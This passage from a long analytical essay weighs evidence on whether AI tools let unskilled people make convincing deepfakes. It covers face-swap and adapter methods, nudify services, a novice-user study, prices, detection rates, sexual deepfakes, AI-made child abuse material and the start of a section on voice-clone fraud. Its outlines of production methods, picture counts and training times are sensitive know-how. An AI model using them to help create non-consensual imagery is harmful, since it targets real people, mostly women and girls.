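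The label "public figures" is too broad. It includes any paper that relies mainly on one of the standard collections of face-swap videos, and the actors in some of those collections were paid volunteers, not celebrities. A detector trained on their faces might also work on a video of a private person. Raza looked for papers that had trained on these collections and then formally tested on sexual deepfakes, live calls or messaging apps, and found none, so it is unknown whether the detectors work in those settings. The 71% is better read as the share of papers about manipulated faces.

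Nobody checked the program's sorting against a sample labelled by hand. But Raza wrote the rules so that ties went to the categories with fewer cases, which works against the paper's thesis. Raza also estimates that the share for public figures would still be about half if every doubtful case had been sorted wrongly. The ranking therefore looks more reliable than the percentages.

The finding that there was almost no work on sexual deepfakes is more doubtful because, as Raza acknowledges, the searches found few papers from security and human-computer interaction conferences. Gibson and colleagues' study appeared at a leading security conference, but its title and abstract contain none of the terms that Raza's relevance filter required. Leaving that study out of a count of detectors is reasonable, since it is about websites, not detection, but the omission means the count understates how much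 attention researchers gave to the problem.

The FBI figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Raza plots several years of complaints involving synthetic media and writes that the FBI has flagged such cases since 2022. But the FBI first reported AI-related complaints separately for 2025, so it is unclear where the earlier figures come from or whether they count the same thing. The chart also compares growth in papers, complaints and child abuse videos. Because the video count starts at 13, even an increase of several hundred times would not show that this harm is larger than another.

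What researchers studied also differed from what people predicted. Raza points out that laboratories cannot freely share sexual images of real people and cannot collect child abuse material at all, whereas face-swap videos are plentiful. A researcher who thought sexual abuse was the greater danger might still have written about face swaps. Raza traces the focus on public figures partly to Chesney and Citron, but their article also listed blackmail and career sabotage.

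Raza also considers whether detectors prevented a political disaster, and replies that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the known fakes, while nobody has produced a record of fakes that detectors stopped. Brundage and colleagues had warned of harm only if defences were inadequate, so effective detectors could have explained why their warning failed. Raza's reply weakens that explanation, but leaves open whether laws, platform rules or restrictions on AI tools discouraged people from trying.

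On sexual deepfakes and fraud, Raza is closer to Gibson than to Giles. Raza rejects the argument that these are really problems of policing and social behaviour, and calls synthetic media a "force multiplier" that changed the scale of the harm and who suffers it. Raza's evidence therefore supports the claim that the expected political threat did not arrive, but not the claim that a lack of skill had never held anyone back.

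### Expertise as a product

A third answer is that the forecasters were right that almost anyone would be able to get a fake, but many were wrong to expect almost anyone to make one. Behind a nudify service, somebody still has to choose a model, adapt it, find the hardware, correct its faults and keep the site running. Once that person has done the work, any number of customers can use the service, so harm can grow while the number of people who understand the technology stays small.

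The trade in custom work is evidence for this. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 200 nudify services for non-technical users, but also more than 1,700 paid services that create deepfakes. People would have little reason to pay someone else if ready-made tools met every need. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on an ordinary freelance site, including some to train a custom explicit model. Most advertised features that could produce deepfakes, though this doesn't show how many customers wanted images of real people without consent.

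*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 323 requests for custom deepfakes of real people on a model-sharing site where users offer rewards for such work, and classed only 24 as sexual.

Sharing lets even more people use a small amount of skilled work. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models with just under 15 million downloads, an average of more than 400 each. One person can download many models, but the total still suggests that far more people use them than make them. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, 61 named accounts posted about a fifth of the sexual deepfakes, mostly for people who could not make their own.

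Some of those makers also teach. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes experts on one forum showing newcomers how to run models on their own computers, while promoters on Reddit steer less skilled people to paid products and earn commissions. The teaching complicates the account, because a newcomer who learns the method gains expertise and no longer needs a supplier.

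Gibson and colleagues could accept nearly all of this and still hold that the barrier fell, because their claim is about the person who uploads the photograph. The difference matters most for prevention, because closing a website takes the ability away from its users, at least until they find another, but not from people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. The growth that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found after MrDeepFakes closed suggests that replacements are easy to find.

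### Where the answers part

Part of the disagreement is over what "convincing" means. Giles and Hwang were thinking of political videos that reporters would examine and compare with the original. A cloned voice has to fool only one worried relative or employee for the length of a phone call, and a sexual deepfake doesn't have to fool anyone. Unskilled people could therefore make fakes that are good enough for one harm but not for another.

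They also disagree about whether to judge the forecasts by access or by harm. Access is no longer much disputed, and even Giles and Hwang expected easy tools in 2020. Chesney and Citron also predicted many kinds of serious harm. Readers who give most weight to sexual abuse will think they were largely right, unlike those who took the warnings to be mainly about elections.

It is harder to tell whether skill was the binding limit, meaning one whose removal changes what people do. The growth in sexual deepfakes suggests that something had been holding people back, but the new tools reduced the time and money needed as well as the skill, so the growth doesn't show which mattered most. Some people could already pay a stranger to make a fake in 2018. For political deception, the years after the tools became easy to use test Giles's argument better than 2017 did, because by then unskilled people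 could make fakes too.

Finally, they differ on how much it matters that the change came later than predicted. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose AI models let people with no technical skill target any woman using a single photograph. *Maclean's* had expected that in 2019 off-the-shelf programs would let anyone make convincing forgeries. A warning four years early still gave legislators time to act, and Congress did not pass the Take It Down Act until 2025. But four years is a large error for someone deciding which forecasters to trust about the next technology.

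The sceptics' verdict could also change with time. Raza accepts that the 2028 elections may differ from those of 2024, and Chesney, Citron and Farid wrote in 2020 that the greatest impact of deepfakes on large platforms was probably still to come. Neither side gave a date by which it would admit it was wrong.

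## How much skill a convincing face swap or fake image takes

Each new kind of tool since 2017 has removed some of the work of making a deepfake and left the rest to the user.

### The 2017 face swap

The software behind the first Reddit clips used a pair of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from those numbers. Training adjusts the network until the rebuilt pictures closely match the originals.

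For a face swap, the two autoencoders share one encoder, *E*, but each person has a separate decoder. Call the performer A and the target B. Training on many pictures of both people reduces two errors together:

‖*x*_A − *D*_A(*E*(*x*_A))‖ and ‖*x*_B − *D*_B(*E*(*x*_B))‖

Here *x*_A is a picture of the performer, *x*_B is a picture of the target, and *D*_A and *D*_B are their decoders. Because both faces go through the same encoder, *E*, its output comes to describe mainly what they have in common, such as head angle, expression and lighting. Each decoder learns one person's features. To make the swap, the program runs a frame of the performer through the shared encoder and then the target's decoder, giving *D*_B(*E*(*x*_A)). This produces the target's face with the performer's expression, and the program blends that face back into the frame.

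With this method, users no longer had to paint or model a face by hand, as film studios paid artists to do, but they still had plenty of other work. A decoder draws a face well only from angles and with expressions that its training pictures covered, so users had to find pictures of any that were missing. They also had to pick suitable footage, since the performer's head, hair and body stay in the shot.

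*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined the site in late 2023, when its members had been refining the method for more than five years. Experienced members still recommended using 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face and matching the two people's lighting, facial structure and skin tone. The two most popular programs were free but complicated, and half of the threads in the forum sections on sexual deepfake videos were about troubleshooting. Many members also rented computing time because they lacked a powerful enough graphics card.

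### Swapping from a single photograph

The next kind of tool moved the training from the user to the developer. The developer trains one network on pictures of a great many people, until it can combine the identity in one photograph with the pose and expression in another. The user then supplies only one photograph of the target. A related method animates a still photograph by tracking points on another person's face in a video and moving the matching parts of the photograph the same way.

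With these tools, users no longer had to collect thousands of pictures or judge when a model had trained for long enough. Their weakness is that a photograph taken from the front shows little of the face in profile, so the network has to fill in the rest from what it learned about other people's faces.

Han and colleagues found 141 software projects linked from the forum, 17 of which could work from little data. Some members praised these tools for simple videos, while others complained about the results in complicated ones. The maker of one face-swapping product admitted in a thread that faces turned to the side or partly hidden were difficult for "all deepfake methods". A beginner could therefore get a passable clip of someone looking at the camera, but harder shots still needed a practised user with a large set of pictures.

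### Image generators and adapters

A face swap needs an existing picture or video to put the face into, while a diffusion model can make a new picture. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description.

A general model has seen few pictures, or none, of most private people, so typing their name will not produce their likeness. An adapter fills this gap. Each layer of an image model contains a large grid of numbers, *W*. Ordinary retraining changes all of them, which takes a lot of computing power. The adapter method leaves *W* as it is and adds the product of two much narrower grids:

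*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. If *B* is 4,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,000, training has to set only 128,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16 million. A good home computer can do this training, and the resulting file is small enough to share easily.

*Deepfakes on Demand* puts the training time for an adapter at about 15 minutes and the minimum number of pictures at about 20. The researchers took both figures from online guides and from descriptions by people who had made adapters, and did not make any themselves. Some of the most popular models used around 200 pictures. The 15 minutes excludes the time a beginner spends learning the software and repeating failed attempts.

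Many users can skip this step, because somebody else has already made the adapter. The almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people mentioned earlier were all on one platform, and about 80% of them were adapters. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted 2,804 accounts that had uploaded at least one. One account had uploaded 975, but almost half had uploaded only one, which suggests that occasional users could make them too. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when a new open-weight image model came out that produced better pictures and was easier to adapt. They reached almost 2,400 that December.

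The 35,000 figure counts models that uploaders tagged "Celebrity". It does not show how many models were made for sexual abuse, which uploaders had a reason to hide because of the platform's rules on sexual images of real people. The ready-made models also cover only people whom someone has already chosen to copy.

Diffusion models can also redraw one part of a photograph and leave the rest unchanged, a technique called inpainting. Nudify services use it to replace clothing with an invented body. Because the face comes from the original photograph, the method needs no adapter and no training on the person shown.

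### Services that run the model

An open-weight model is still awkward for a beginner to install and run. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, therefore lists models separately from the websites and apps that give people access to them. A hosted service runs the model on its own computers, so its customers don't need a graphics card and may never learn which model they are using.

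Gibson and colleagues examined 20 nudify websites and found that customers could often pay extra for results they would otherwise have needed skill to produce themselves. Seven sites sold better image quality and eight sold faster results. One site let customers hire a person to use AI tools on their behalf.

The customer of an automatic service still needs a photograph of the target and usually some money. If the result is bad, the customer of a simple website can do little except try again, while someone running a model at home can change its settings or repair the flaw.

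### Turning a photograph into a video

Image-to-video models extend the same approach from single pictures to video. The user supplies a photograph and describes what should happen, and the model generates a short clip that starts from the photograph or uses it as a reference. The user therefore doesn't need the performer or the existing footage that a face-swapped video requires.

Cui and colleagues collected posts from an anonymous forum between late January and early March 2026. Of the 24,105 sexual deepfakes they identified, 34% were videos, most of them five to eight seconds long. When they checked a random sample of 200 videos, more than 98% were AI-made sexual content. Earlier research on the use of image models largely left out video, so we can't tell from the 34% how quickly video's share grew.

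Video still requires more equipment than images do. Cui and colleagues estimate that a typical open-weight video model needs three times as much graphics memory as an image model. With one family of models, making a clip through a paid online service cost about 17 times as much as making an image. They also found two beginners' guides that assumed no knowledge of machine learning. Much of the video guide was about cutting the time to make a clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to five.

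### A test with beginners

The histories of these tools show what each tool made unnecessary, but not how many beginners succeed with them. Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues tested this in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023). They knew of no earlier study that had done so.

The study invited 52 people through a university mailing list, in four equal groups. One group had taken only introductory computing courses, another had taken several computing courses, a third had studied machine learning and the last had studied visual effects. Thirty-nine people completed the first session. Only three of them had ever tried to make a deepfake, using phone apps, but the participants were not new to computers, and 11 had taken a machine-learning course.

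Participants had to make a video of Kevin, a member of the research project, saying "Hello everyone, my name is Kevin and this is a Deepfake video". They received three videos of him, each about an hour long, and a six-second clip of someone else speaking the sentence. They had two hours and could use any tool they could find.

The researchers then invited the same people to a second session, which 29 completed. This time the researchers gave them two named programs, one to clone the voice and one to match Kevin's lips to the new speech, with a tutorial for each. Both programs ran on Google's computers, so everyone had similar hardware. This session did not involve a face swap, because the lip-matching program keeps the person's own face and redraws the mouth.

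A fake counted as complete if the participant used deepfake tools to make both the sound and the picture and then joined them, however poor the result.

| Result after two hours | Any tool (39 people) | Named tools (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fake | 9 (23.1%) | 17 (58.6%) |
| Fake picture only | 6 (15.4%) | 0 |
| Fake sound only | 4 (10.3%) | 9 (31.0%) |
| Neither | 20 (51.3%) | 3 (10.3%) |

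Success rose by 35.5 percentage points, or about 2.5 times. The increase measures the value of being told which tools to use and how to use them. It is not uplift in the strict sense, because participants had AI tools in both sessions.

Mehta and colleagues concluded that finding the right tool was the main difficulty, followed by getting it to work. But half of the 28 requests for help in the first session were about debugging, and only 14% were about identifying a tool, which suggests the opposite order. People who had picked a bad tool may not have known they needed help, so the requests don't settle which problem was harder. The second session doesn't either, because it solved both problems at once.

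Other features of the study may have made the gain look larger than it was. The participants had already spent two hours on the same task, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Ten people had also dropped out between the sessions. They included four of the 11 who had studied machine learning and three of the ten who had taken only introductory courses, so the dropouts were not mainly the least experienced. But if all ten had stayed and failed, the second success rate would have been 17 out of 39, or 44%, and the gain would have shrunk to 20.5 points.

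The task was easier than it would be in real life in some ways, but harder in others. Participants who were stuck for more than ten minutes could ask a researcher for guidance, though the researchers did not fix the problem for them. Kevin also faced the camera throughout his three hours of footage, which is far better material than most private people have online. But someone who wants to harm a particular person can spend days on it, and many participants said they could have finished with more time.

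### How good the beginners' fakes were

Five examiners in their twenties, who knew that the videos might be fake, judged the results. None of the fakes from either session convinced them with the sound on, but with it off, all five agreed that the videos from the second session looked realistic and free of distortion. The cloned voice sounded only vaguely like Kevin, and when the examiners looked very carefully, they could see that the lips were slightly out of sync in places.

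The pictures were therefore good enough once the participants had a suitable program, but the sound and timing were not. The finding that none was convincing is weaker than it seems. Kevin's sentence identifies the video as a deepfake, which could have influenced anyone judging it with the sound on. The paper gives no figure for how often the same examiners mistook genuine clips for fakes. Someone glancing at the video on a phone, without being warned that it might be fake, would probably be easier to fool.

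The researchers also ran the videos through detection software, which labelled 53% of those from the first session as fake and 27% as suspicious. The paper's summary combines these into 80% "classified" as fake. One student with a visual-effects background had altered Kevin's lips in an ordinary video editor, and at least one of the four detection methods gave that video only 7 out of 100, where 100 means fake. Conventional video-editing skill could therefore evade a detector designed to find AI-made fakes.

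The success rates of 23% and 59% are for the named programs, which date from 2019 and 2020, before the image generators and video models described above were widely available. Far more beginners would probably finish with a hosted service, but finding out how many would produce something convincing would require repeating the experiment.

### What people charge

Prices measure skill less directly. If a fake is hard to make, a buyer has to pay for somebody's time and experience.

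Han and colleagues searched 2,863 paid requests and replies on MrDeepFakes and found 58 posts that named a price for a video. Prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. These were offers and asking prices, not completed sales, and most bargaining took place in private. Sellers charged according to the quality the buyer wanted, how hard the camera angles were and how many pictures of the target already existed, while the video's length made little difference. A moderator warned that nobody could deliver good work for $10 to $50. The $1,500 figure was another moderator's estimate for a scene that they thought would need a film-effects professional because AI could not produce it.

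In *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025) compared the $87.50 with an average of $0.64 on nudify websites and concluded that the gap reflected "a collapse in barriers". The ratio of about 137 to 1 overstates the fall, because the $87.50 is for a video and the $0.64 is for a single image. The $0.64 is also uncertain. The article does not explain how it was calculated, and the longer conference paper by Gibson and colleagues reports an average of $0.31 per image for the cheapest paid plan on each of 19 sites, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00.

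The one site in that sample where a person did the work charged $20 an image, about 65 times the $0.31 average. This comparison is fairer because both prices are for images, although the $20 comes from a single seller. That seller's workers also used AI tools, so the extra money paid mainly for human labour.

The price of a long video may have fallen much less than the comparison with single images implies, if it has fallen at all. If a nudify service charged 17 times as much for a clip as for an image, in line with the cost difference that Cui and colleagues found, a service that charged $0.64 for an image would charge about $11 for a clip. A minute of video made from five-second clips would then cost about $130, more than the average commission. This is a rough calculation, and actual services may charge quite differently.

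Han and colleagues gathered their data in October and November 2023, and the survey of nudify sites took place in July 2024. Both products were on sale at about the same time, so the two averages don't show a change over time either. Han and colleagues describe a market that had split into quick, cheap fakes and expensive custom work.

Prices have not clearly fallen further since 2024. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies online harms, reports that most of the tools it found had a free tier and that paid content cost as little as $1 an image. That is no cheaper than on the 2024 sites, though the two surveys covered different services.

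### Whether viewers can tell

The quality of the best available fakes is easier to measure than that of a beginner's fakes. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, which the Washington research institute CSIS published a week before the 2024 US presidential election, describes a test of nearly 1,300 North Americans aged 18 to 85. They had to tell real media from synthetic media made with publicly available tools.

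Participants correctly judged whether media was real or AI-made 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was 49% for images, 51% for silent video, 54% for audio and 55% for video with sound. Participants did worse when a clip was in a language they did not know. Only 10.7% recognised the most convincing synthetic image as AI-made.

The most successful video was a face swap posted on YouTube in April 2022, which put a German comedian's face on a newsreader. About three quarters of participants thought it was real. It helped that few North Americans would know either woman, many would not understand the language, and a newsreader usually sits still and faces the camera. Even so, the clip shows that a face swap made before the current generation of tools could fool most people who were looking for fakes.

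The test shows what public tools can produce, but not what a beginner usually gets from them. CSIS does not say how experienced the makers were or how many failed attempts they threw away, and it notes that low- and medium-quality fakes still had visible faults. Many deepfakes also have to fool the target's friends or colleagues, who have far more to compare a fake with than a stranger does.

Other studies have found similarly weak performance. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people, whose average accuracy was below 50% for images and never above 60% for audio or text. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), participants correctly judged 60% of 36 video clips, half of them real and half made with newer video generators. This result isn't evidence that viewers have become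 better at spotting deepfakes, because the clips showed historical scenes, film material and nature rather than a particular person the maker wanted to imitate. Participants often mistook real nature clips for AI-generated ones.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people detected fewer fake images of everyday scenes when the images came from more advanced models. If the same holds for pictures of real people, each new model lets beginners make more convincing fakes without learning anything new.

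### The Tom Cruise videos

Helmus used the TikTok videos of a fake Tom Cruise to show how much time and equipment good fakes took, but the videos also depended heavily on human skill. Chris Umé, a Belgian visual-effects artist, made them with Miles Fisher, an actor who already looked and sounded like Cruise.

The face swap changed only the face. The voice, posture and gestures were Fisher's, and people recognise a film star by those as well as by the face. A performer who didn't move like the star would have given the fake away even if the face had been perfect. Umé had to find and repair the places where the new face did not fit, which takes a trained eye.

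Image-to-video models can produce a short clip without an actor, because they generate the movement themselves. The user loses the control that comes from directing a real person, which matters when the clip needs a particular performance from a public figure rather than any plausible movement.

Umé also co-wrote a 2020 paper describing the face-swapping program that Han and colleagues found to be the favourite on MrDeepFakes. The program was free, so the Cruise videos stood out mostly because of the work of two people with years of practice in their own trades.

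## Sexual deepfakes: how many, by whom and of whom

People who think AI removed the skill barrier point mainly to sexual deepfakes. If they are right, these fakes should have become far more common, untrained people should be making many of them, and more of the targets should be private individuals, who usually have few photographs online.

### Counting files, users and people

Easy tools for making sexual deepfakes are older than today's image generators. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* puts the number of active users of DeepNude, a 2019 app that undressed women in photographs, at more than 95,000. One of its sources is Deeptrace, a company that published an early survey of deepfakes that year. The app failed on men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. DeepNude suggests that easy access came in stages, although Indicator dates it to 2023. The user count doesn't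 show how many people got a usable image or how many tried the app on somebody they knew.

Most later counts are of files. The 43,000 sexual deepfakes on MrDeepFakes in November 2023 had built up over nearly six years. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 on an anonymous forum in 41 days, or nearly 600 a day. These two numbers are weak evidence of a sharp rise, because MrDeepFakes centred on videos that took a lot of work, while the forum's items were mainly still images and very short clips. The comparison suggests that a typical fake now takes less work, but it doesn't show how many more people make them. Cui and colleagues also quote an estimate that the chatbot Grok produced 3 million "sexualized" images in 11 days, but that is a looser category than sexual deepfakes.

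*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. More than 14% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered picture showing them nude or in a sexual way. About 8% admitted doing this to someone else. The question covered any digital alteration, including crude Photoshop edits made as a joke, so these percentages are not rates of deepfake abuse.

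The survey still poses a problem for the simplest version of the skill-barrier argument, because it appeared before the tools that Indicator describes. Many people were already willing to make such pictures or threaten to share them, and some had the means. Repeating the survey today would help show whether AI has led new people to make these pictures or given the existing makers a better method.

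### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported the steepest rise. Its analysts identified 3,443 realistic AI-made videos in 2025, more than 260 times the 13 they identified in 2024, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. But IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, only 14% more than the year before. The total rose so little because the number of still images fell by about a third.

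| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 | no figure |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| AI-made still images | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |

The 2024 figure for still images is IWF's two-year total of 15,036 minus the 2025 items and the 13 videos. The 2026 figure, from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), is already 40% above the count for all of 2025, so the fall in still images did not last.

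Part of the rise in videos was probably a change of format. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports analysts' impression that makers were moving from still images to video, though IWF does not record such moves. The rise also started from only 13 videos, so even modest use would have multiplied the count many times once the tools worked. In early 2024 the analysts saw their first AI-made videos, which were face swaps, and then a fully synthetic one that looked like "a choppy succession of photos".

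IWF says its count also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Reports containing realistic AI-made material rose about 2.5-fold, from 193 to 491. Even if that rise came entirely from extra effort by analysts and the public, more effort of the same kind can't explain why the average number of AI-made videos per report rose roughly 100-fold, from 0.07 to 7.

Some of the increase might come from a change in where the analysts looked, because a single site full of videos can substantially change the total. The Japan Times reported that in the first half of 2025 the IWF recorded 210 webpages with AI-made material, five times as many as a year earlier. Those pages held 1,286 videos, compared with two the year before. AI-made videos almost certainly became much more common, but 260-fold is not a reliable estimate of the increase.

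Other errors lower the count. Analysts often recognise material as synthetic only because they know the victim it shows, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). They may therefore mistake a realistic fake of a child they have never seen for a real recording, and this will probably happen more often as the tools improve. By the current count, about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that IWF assessed in 2025 were AI-made.

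The same child can appear in many files, as IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes, so the number of files doesn't show the number of victims either. Report Remove, a service through which British under-18s can ask IWF and the helpline Childline to get sexual pictures of themselves taken down, gives a count closer to individuals. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports that included at least one picture the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The child may be mistaken, and the category includes editing without AI. Children have also been able to mark pictures as faked only since 2025, so some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the option.

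The IWF describes websites that need a single photograph and have given "anyone" the ability to make a video, but it also describes makers who use powerful hardware and workflows that "can take months to master". Its yearly totals don't separate the two groups, so a few hundred skilled people could have made most of the 3,443 videos, or thousands of beginners could have made one each.

### Who makes them

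School cases are better evidence about untrained makers. In August 2024 a wave of sexual deepfakes spread in South Korea, mainly through encrypted messaging apps. It involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and more than 80% of the identified suspects were minors, according to Raza. Few teenagers have thousands of pictures of a classmate, a powerful computer and months of practice with face-swapping software. The Korean cases are hard to explain unless the tools had become much easier to use.

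The 80% figure covers only identified suspects. A pupil who passes a picture around a class is easier to trace than an adult who posts anonymously, and an inquiry into schools will mostly find pupils. Some suspects may also have shared pictures that someone more skilled had made. The figure is good evidence that many minors took part, but it can't be applied to everyone who makes sexual deepfakes.

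In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten adults in Australia who had made sexual deepfakes and 15 who had been victims of this abuse or threats of it. A recruitment company found the participants. The makers were between 22 and 53 years old, and eight were men. Several described the work as trivial. One had searched for a website on Google and "just put the picture in", and another was "actually really surprised at how easy it was". A third maker relied on a friend who paid for access to several video tools.

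Some makers wanted revenge on a former partner, and others wanted to amuse or impress their friends. Several were curious about the tools. "You just want to see what's possible," one explained. Only the victims mentioned money, when four of them said they had been blackmailed by someone they had met online.

Curiosity is unlikely to lead to abuse when the tools are hard to use. In 2018, someone bent on revenge might have learned Photoshop or paid for a custom fake, but someone who was merely curious would probably have given up. Easy tools may therefore raise the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed.

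Flynn and colleagues similarly think that easy tools, social acceptance and a perceived lack of punishment have drawn in people who might otherwise not have committed this abuse. None of the ten makers they interviewed had faced legal consequences, and three victims who went to the police saw no action. But ten interviews can't establish how many new people the tools drew in. Curiosity was rarely a maker's only motive, and all ten shared what they had made. Seven had also shared real sexual images of other people without consent, so AI may have given them a new way to commit abuse they were already committing.

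One maker was proud of a fake because his friends had asked, "How'd you do that?" Such admiration depends on people thinking the work is difficult, so it should become rarer as more of them discover the same apps, but people can still make fakes for laughs or revenge.

Some people still ask someone else to make the fake. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests on the forum they studied and found a matching fake in the same thread for 22.6% of them. The true share is probably higher, because they matched people by their faces and some fakes don't show a face clearly. The most prolific named account posted 780 items. Requests peaked when it opened new threads, so one willing supplier could prompt requests from many people.

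Many people on the forum wait for a stranger to do something that a website can do in minutes, perhaps because some don't want to pay or want a kind of video that the simple services don't offer. The forum is good evidence that unskilled people still use skilled ones, but it can't show what share of all sexual deepfakes is made this way, because anyone content with a nudify service has no reason to post a request.

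### Who appears in them

Most known targets are women and girls. In IWF's 2025 figures, 97% of the AI-made images showed girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a civil-society group, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress on eleven websites, and that 25 of the 26 were women. Among the models that forum users shared, Cui and colleagues found 864 adapters for making sexual images of a particular person, and 98.6% of these were for images of female celebrities.

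It is harder to establish whether makers have turned from celebrities to private people. Cui and colleagues started with 3,661 threads containing 49,874 images and videos. One program picked out the sexual still images, a second classified them as AI-generated or not, and a third searched for real photographs in which AI had replaced the clothing. This left 15,902 images. The researchers added all 8,203 videos without sorting them, relying on a check of a sample.

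Two AI agents then sorted the items by target. The first agent proposed a label, and the second had to confirm it before an item went into the celebrity group. The researchers counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one social network as a celebrity. By this method, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities (53.5% of images and 60.3% of videos). Cui and colleagues compared the overall figure with 4.7% in earlier work and concluded that the abuse had shifted towards people in the users' own social circles.

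The two percentages don't form a clean trend. MrDeepFakes had a celebrity-only rule, which would keep any figure from that site low, and the newer forum's format favours private targets. People can often find an existing fake of a film star, but they have to make or request one of a neighbour. Some suppliers on the forum refuse to do celebrities. Others ask for the target's name and relationship to the requester, which ties the picture to an identifiable person.

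Earlier researchers may also have missed private targets. On the forum, fakes of private people rarely spread beyond the thread where they first appeared, while fakes of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads. A sample of large public sites would therefore contain mostly celebrities. Early reports about FakeApp show that people already wanted to target acquaintances. A fair test would compare the same forum, with the same rules, in 2018 and 2026.

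The 55.8% is also uncertain. The agents sorted 88 of 100 hand-labelled images correctly. If those images are representative, about 12% of the collection is in the wrong group. Even if every error ran in the same direction, the true share of people who are not celebrities would be between about 44% and 68%. But because the sample is small, the true accuracy could be as low as 80%, which would widen the range to between 36% and 76%.

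The errors probably make the figure too high. Minor celebrities are hard to recognise, and the second agent's check puts doubtful cases in the non-celebrity group. None of the sorting steps tests whether an image that AI generated from scratch shows a real person, so an invented woman would also count as a sexual deepfake of a non-celebrity.

None of these problems is likely to bring the figure down to near 4.7%. The share among requests was higher, about three quarters, which also suggests a figure well above 4.7%. Private people were clearly common targets on this forum in early 2026, but nobody knows how common they were on similar forums before then.

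Comparisons within the forum avoid the problem of different rules. Private people appeared more often in videos than in images, and the usual way of making such a video needs only one photograph. One image model, for which people have shared many celebrity adapters, produced 36.4% of the fully AI-generated images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. Both differences fit the idea that private people become easier targets when a method needs fewer photographs. This is better evidence for an effect of access than the comparison with 4.7%, but it is still not strong, because the gap between videos and images is only seven percentage points and the researchers checked the celebrity sorting only on images.

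### A fake that nobody has to believe

These cases don't confirm that AI lets beginners make high-quality fakes, because a sexual deepfake only has to be recognisable to do harm. That is a lower standard than being believable, and nudify services meet it easily because they keep the real face. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes the early face swaps as inconsistent and less realistic than today's images, yet extremely harmful to the people they showed.

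Some of the fakes described in interviews by Flynn and colleagues were never meant to fool anyone. One man made sexual images of his male friends for stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Another made images of a friend to mock him for seeming gay. Both men considered the images a joke. A woman whose faked picture had circulated among her acquaintances also thought the maker had meant it as a joke, but said it went much too far.

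Makers often treated the falseness of the picture as an excuse. One thought it harmful to pass a fake off as real, but distinguished this from cases where "it's clearly done as a joke". Similar reasoning kept sexual deepfakes out of the laws on intimate images in England and Wales until 2023. The excuse addresses only the harm of deceiving viewers. The person in the picture already knows it is false, and is humiliated because other people look at it.

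Realism can still make the harm worse. Someone had put one victim's face on pornographic pictures, which she recalled "did look very much like me". A clumsy collage might have hurt her less. Some forms of the abuse also depend on people believing that the fake is real. One man threatened to fake a nude picture of a friend and tell people she had sent it to him. Another woman found that someone had opened an account in her name and mixed her own photographs with faked nudes. Blackmailers also gain from the victim's fear that family or colleagues will be fooled, though in all these cases the fake may only need to convince people who glance at it.

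Untrained people can now make a recognisable sexual image of someone they know. The evidence that they can make a highly realistic one is much weaker. Most of the AI-made material that IWF found in early 2025 was realistic enough for UK law to treat it as actual footage, but IWF's analysts link many of the images they see to elaborate workflows and months of practice. The existence of realistic material therefore doesn't show that a beginner could have made it.

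## Voice cloning and impersonation fraud

A fraudster's fake, unlike a sexual deepfake, has to convince someone long enough for them to send money. Voice clones work well for this because relatives and managers often ask for money by phone, and a phone call conveys only the voice.

### From hours of recordings to a short sample

One older way to copy a voice by computer is to cut up recordings of a person and join the pieces into new sentences. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reports that imitating someone this way would probably take many hours of recordings. Someone also has to mark where each sound occurs, choose pieces that fit together and smooth the joins. A company could pay an actor to read in a studio, but a fraudster copying a stranger rarely had the recordings or the editing skill.

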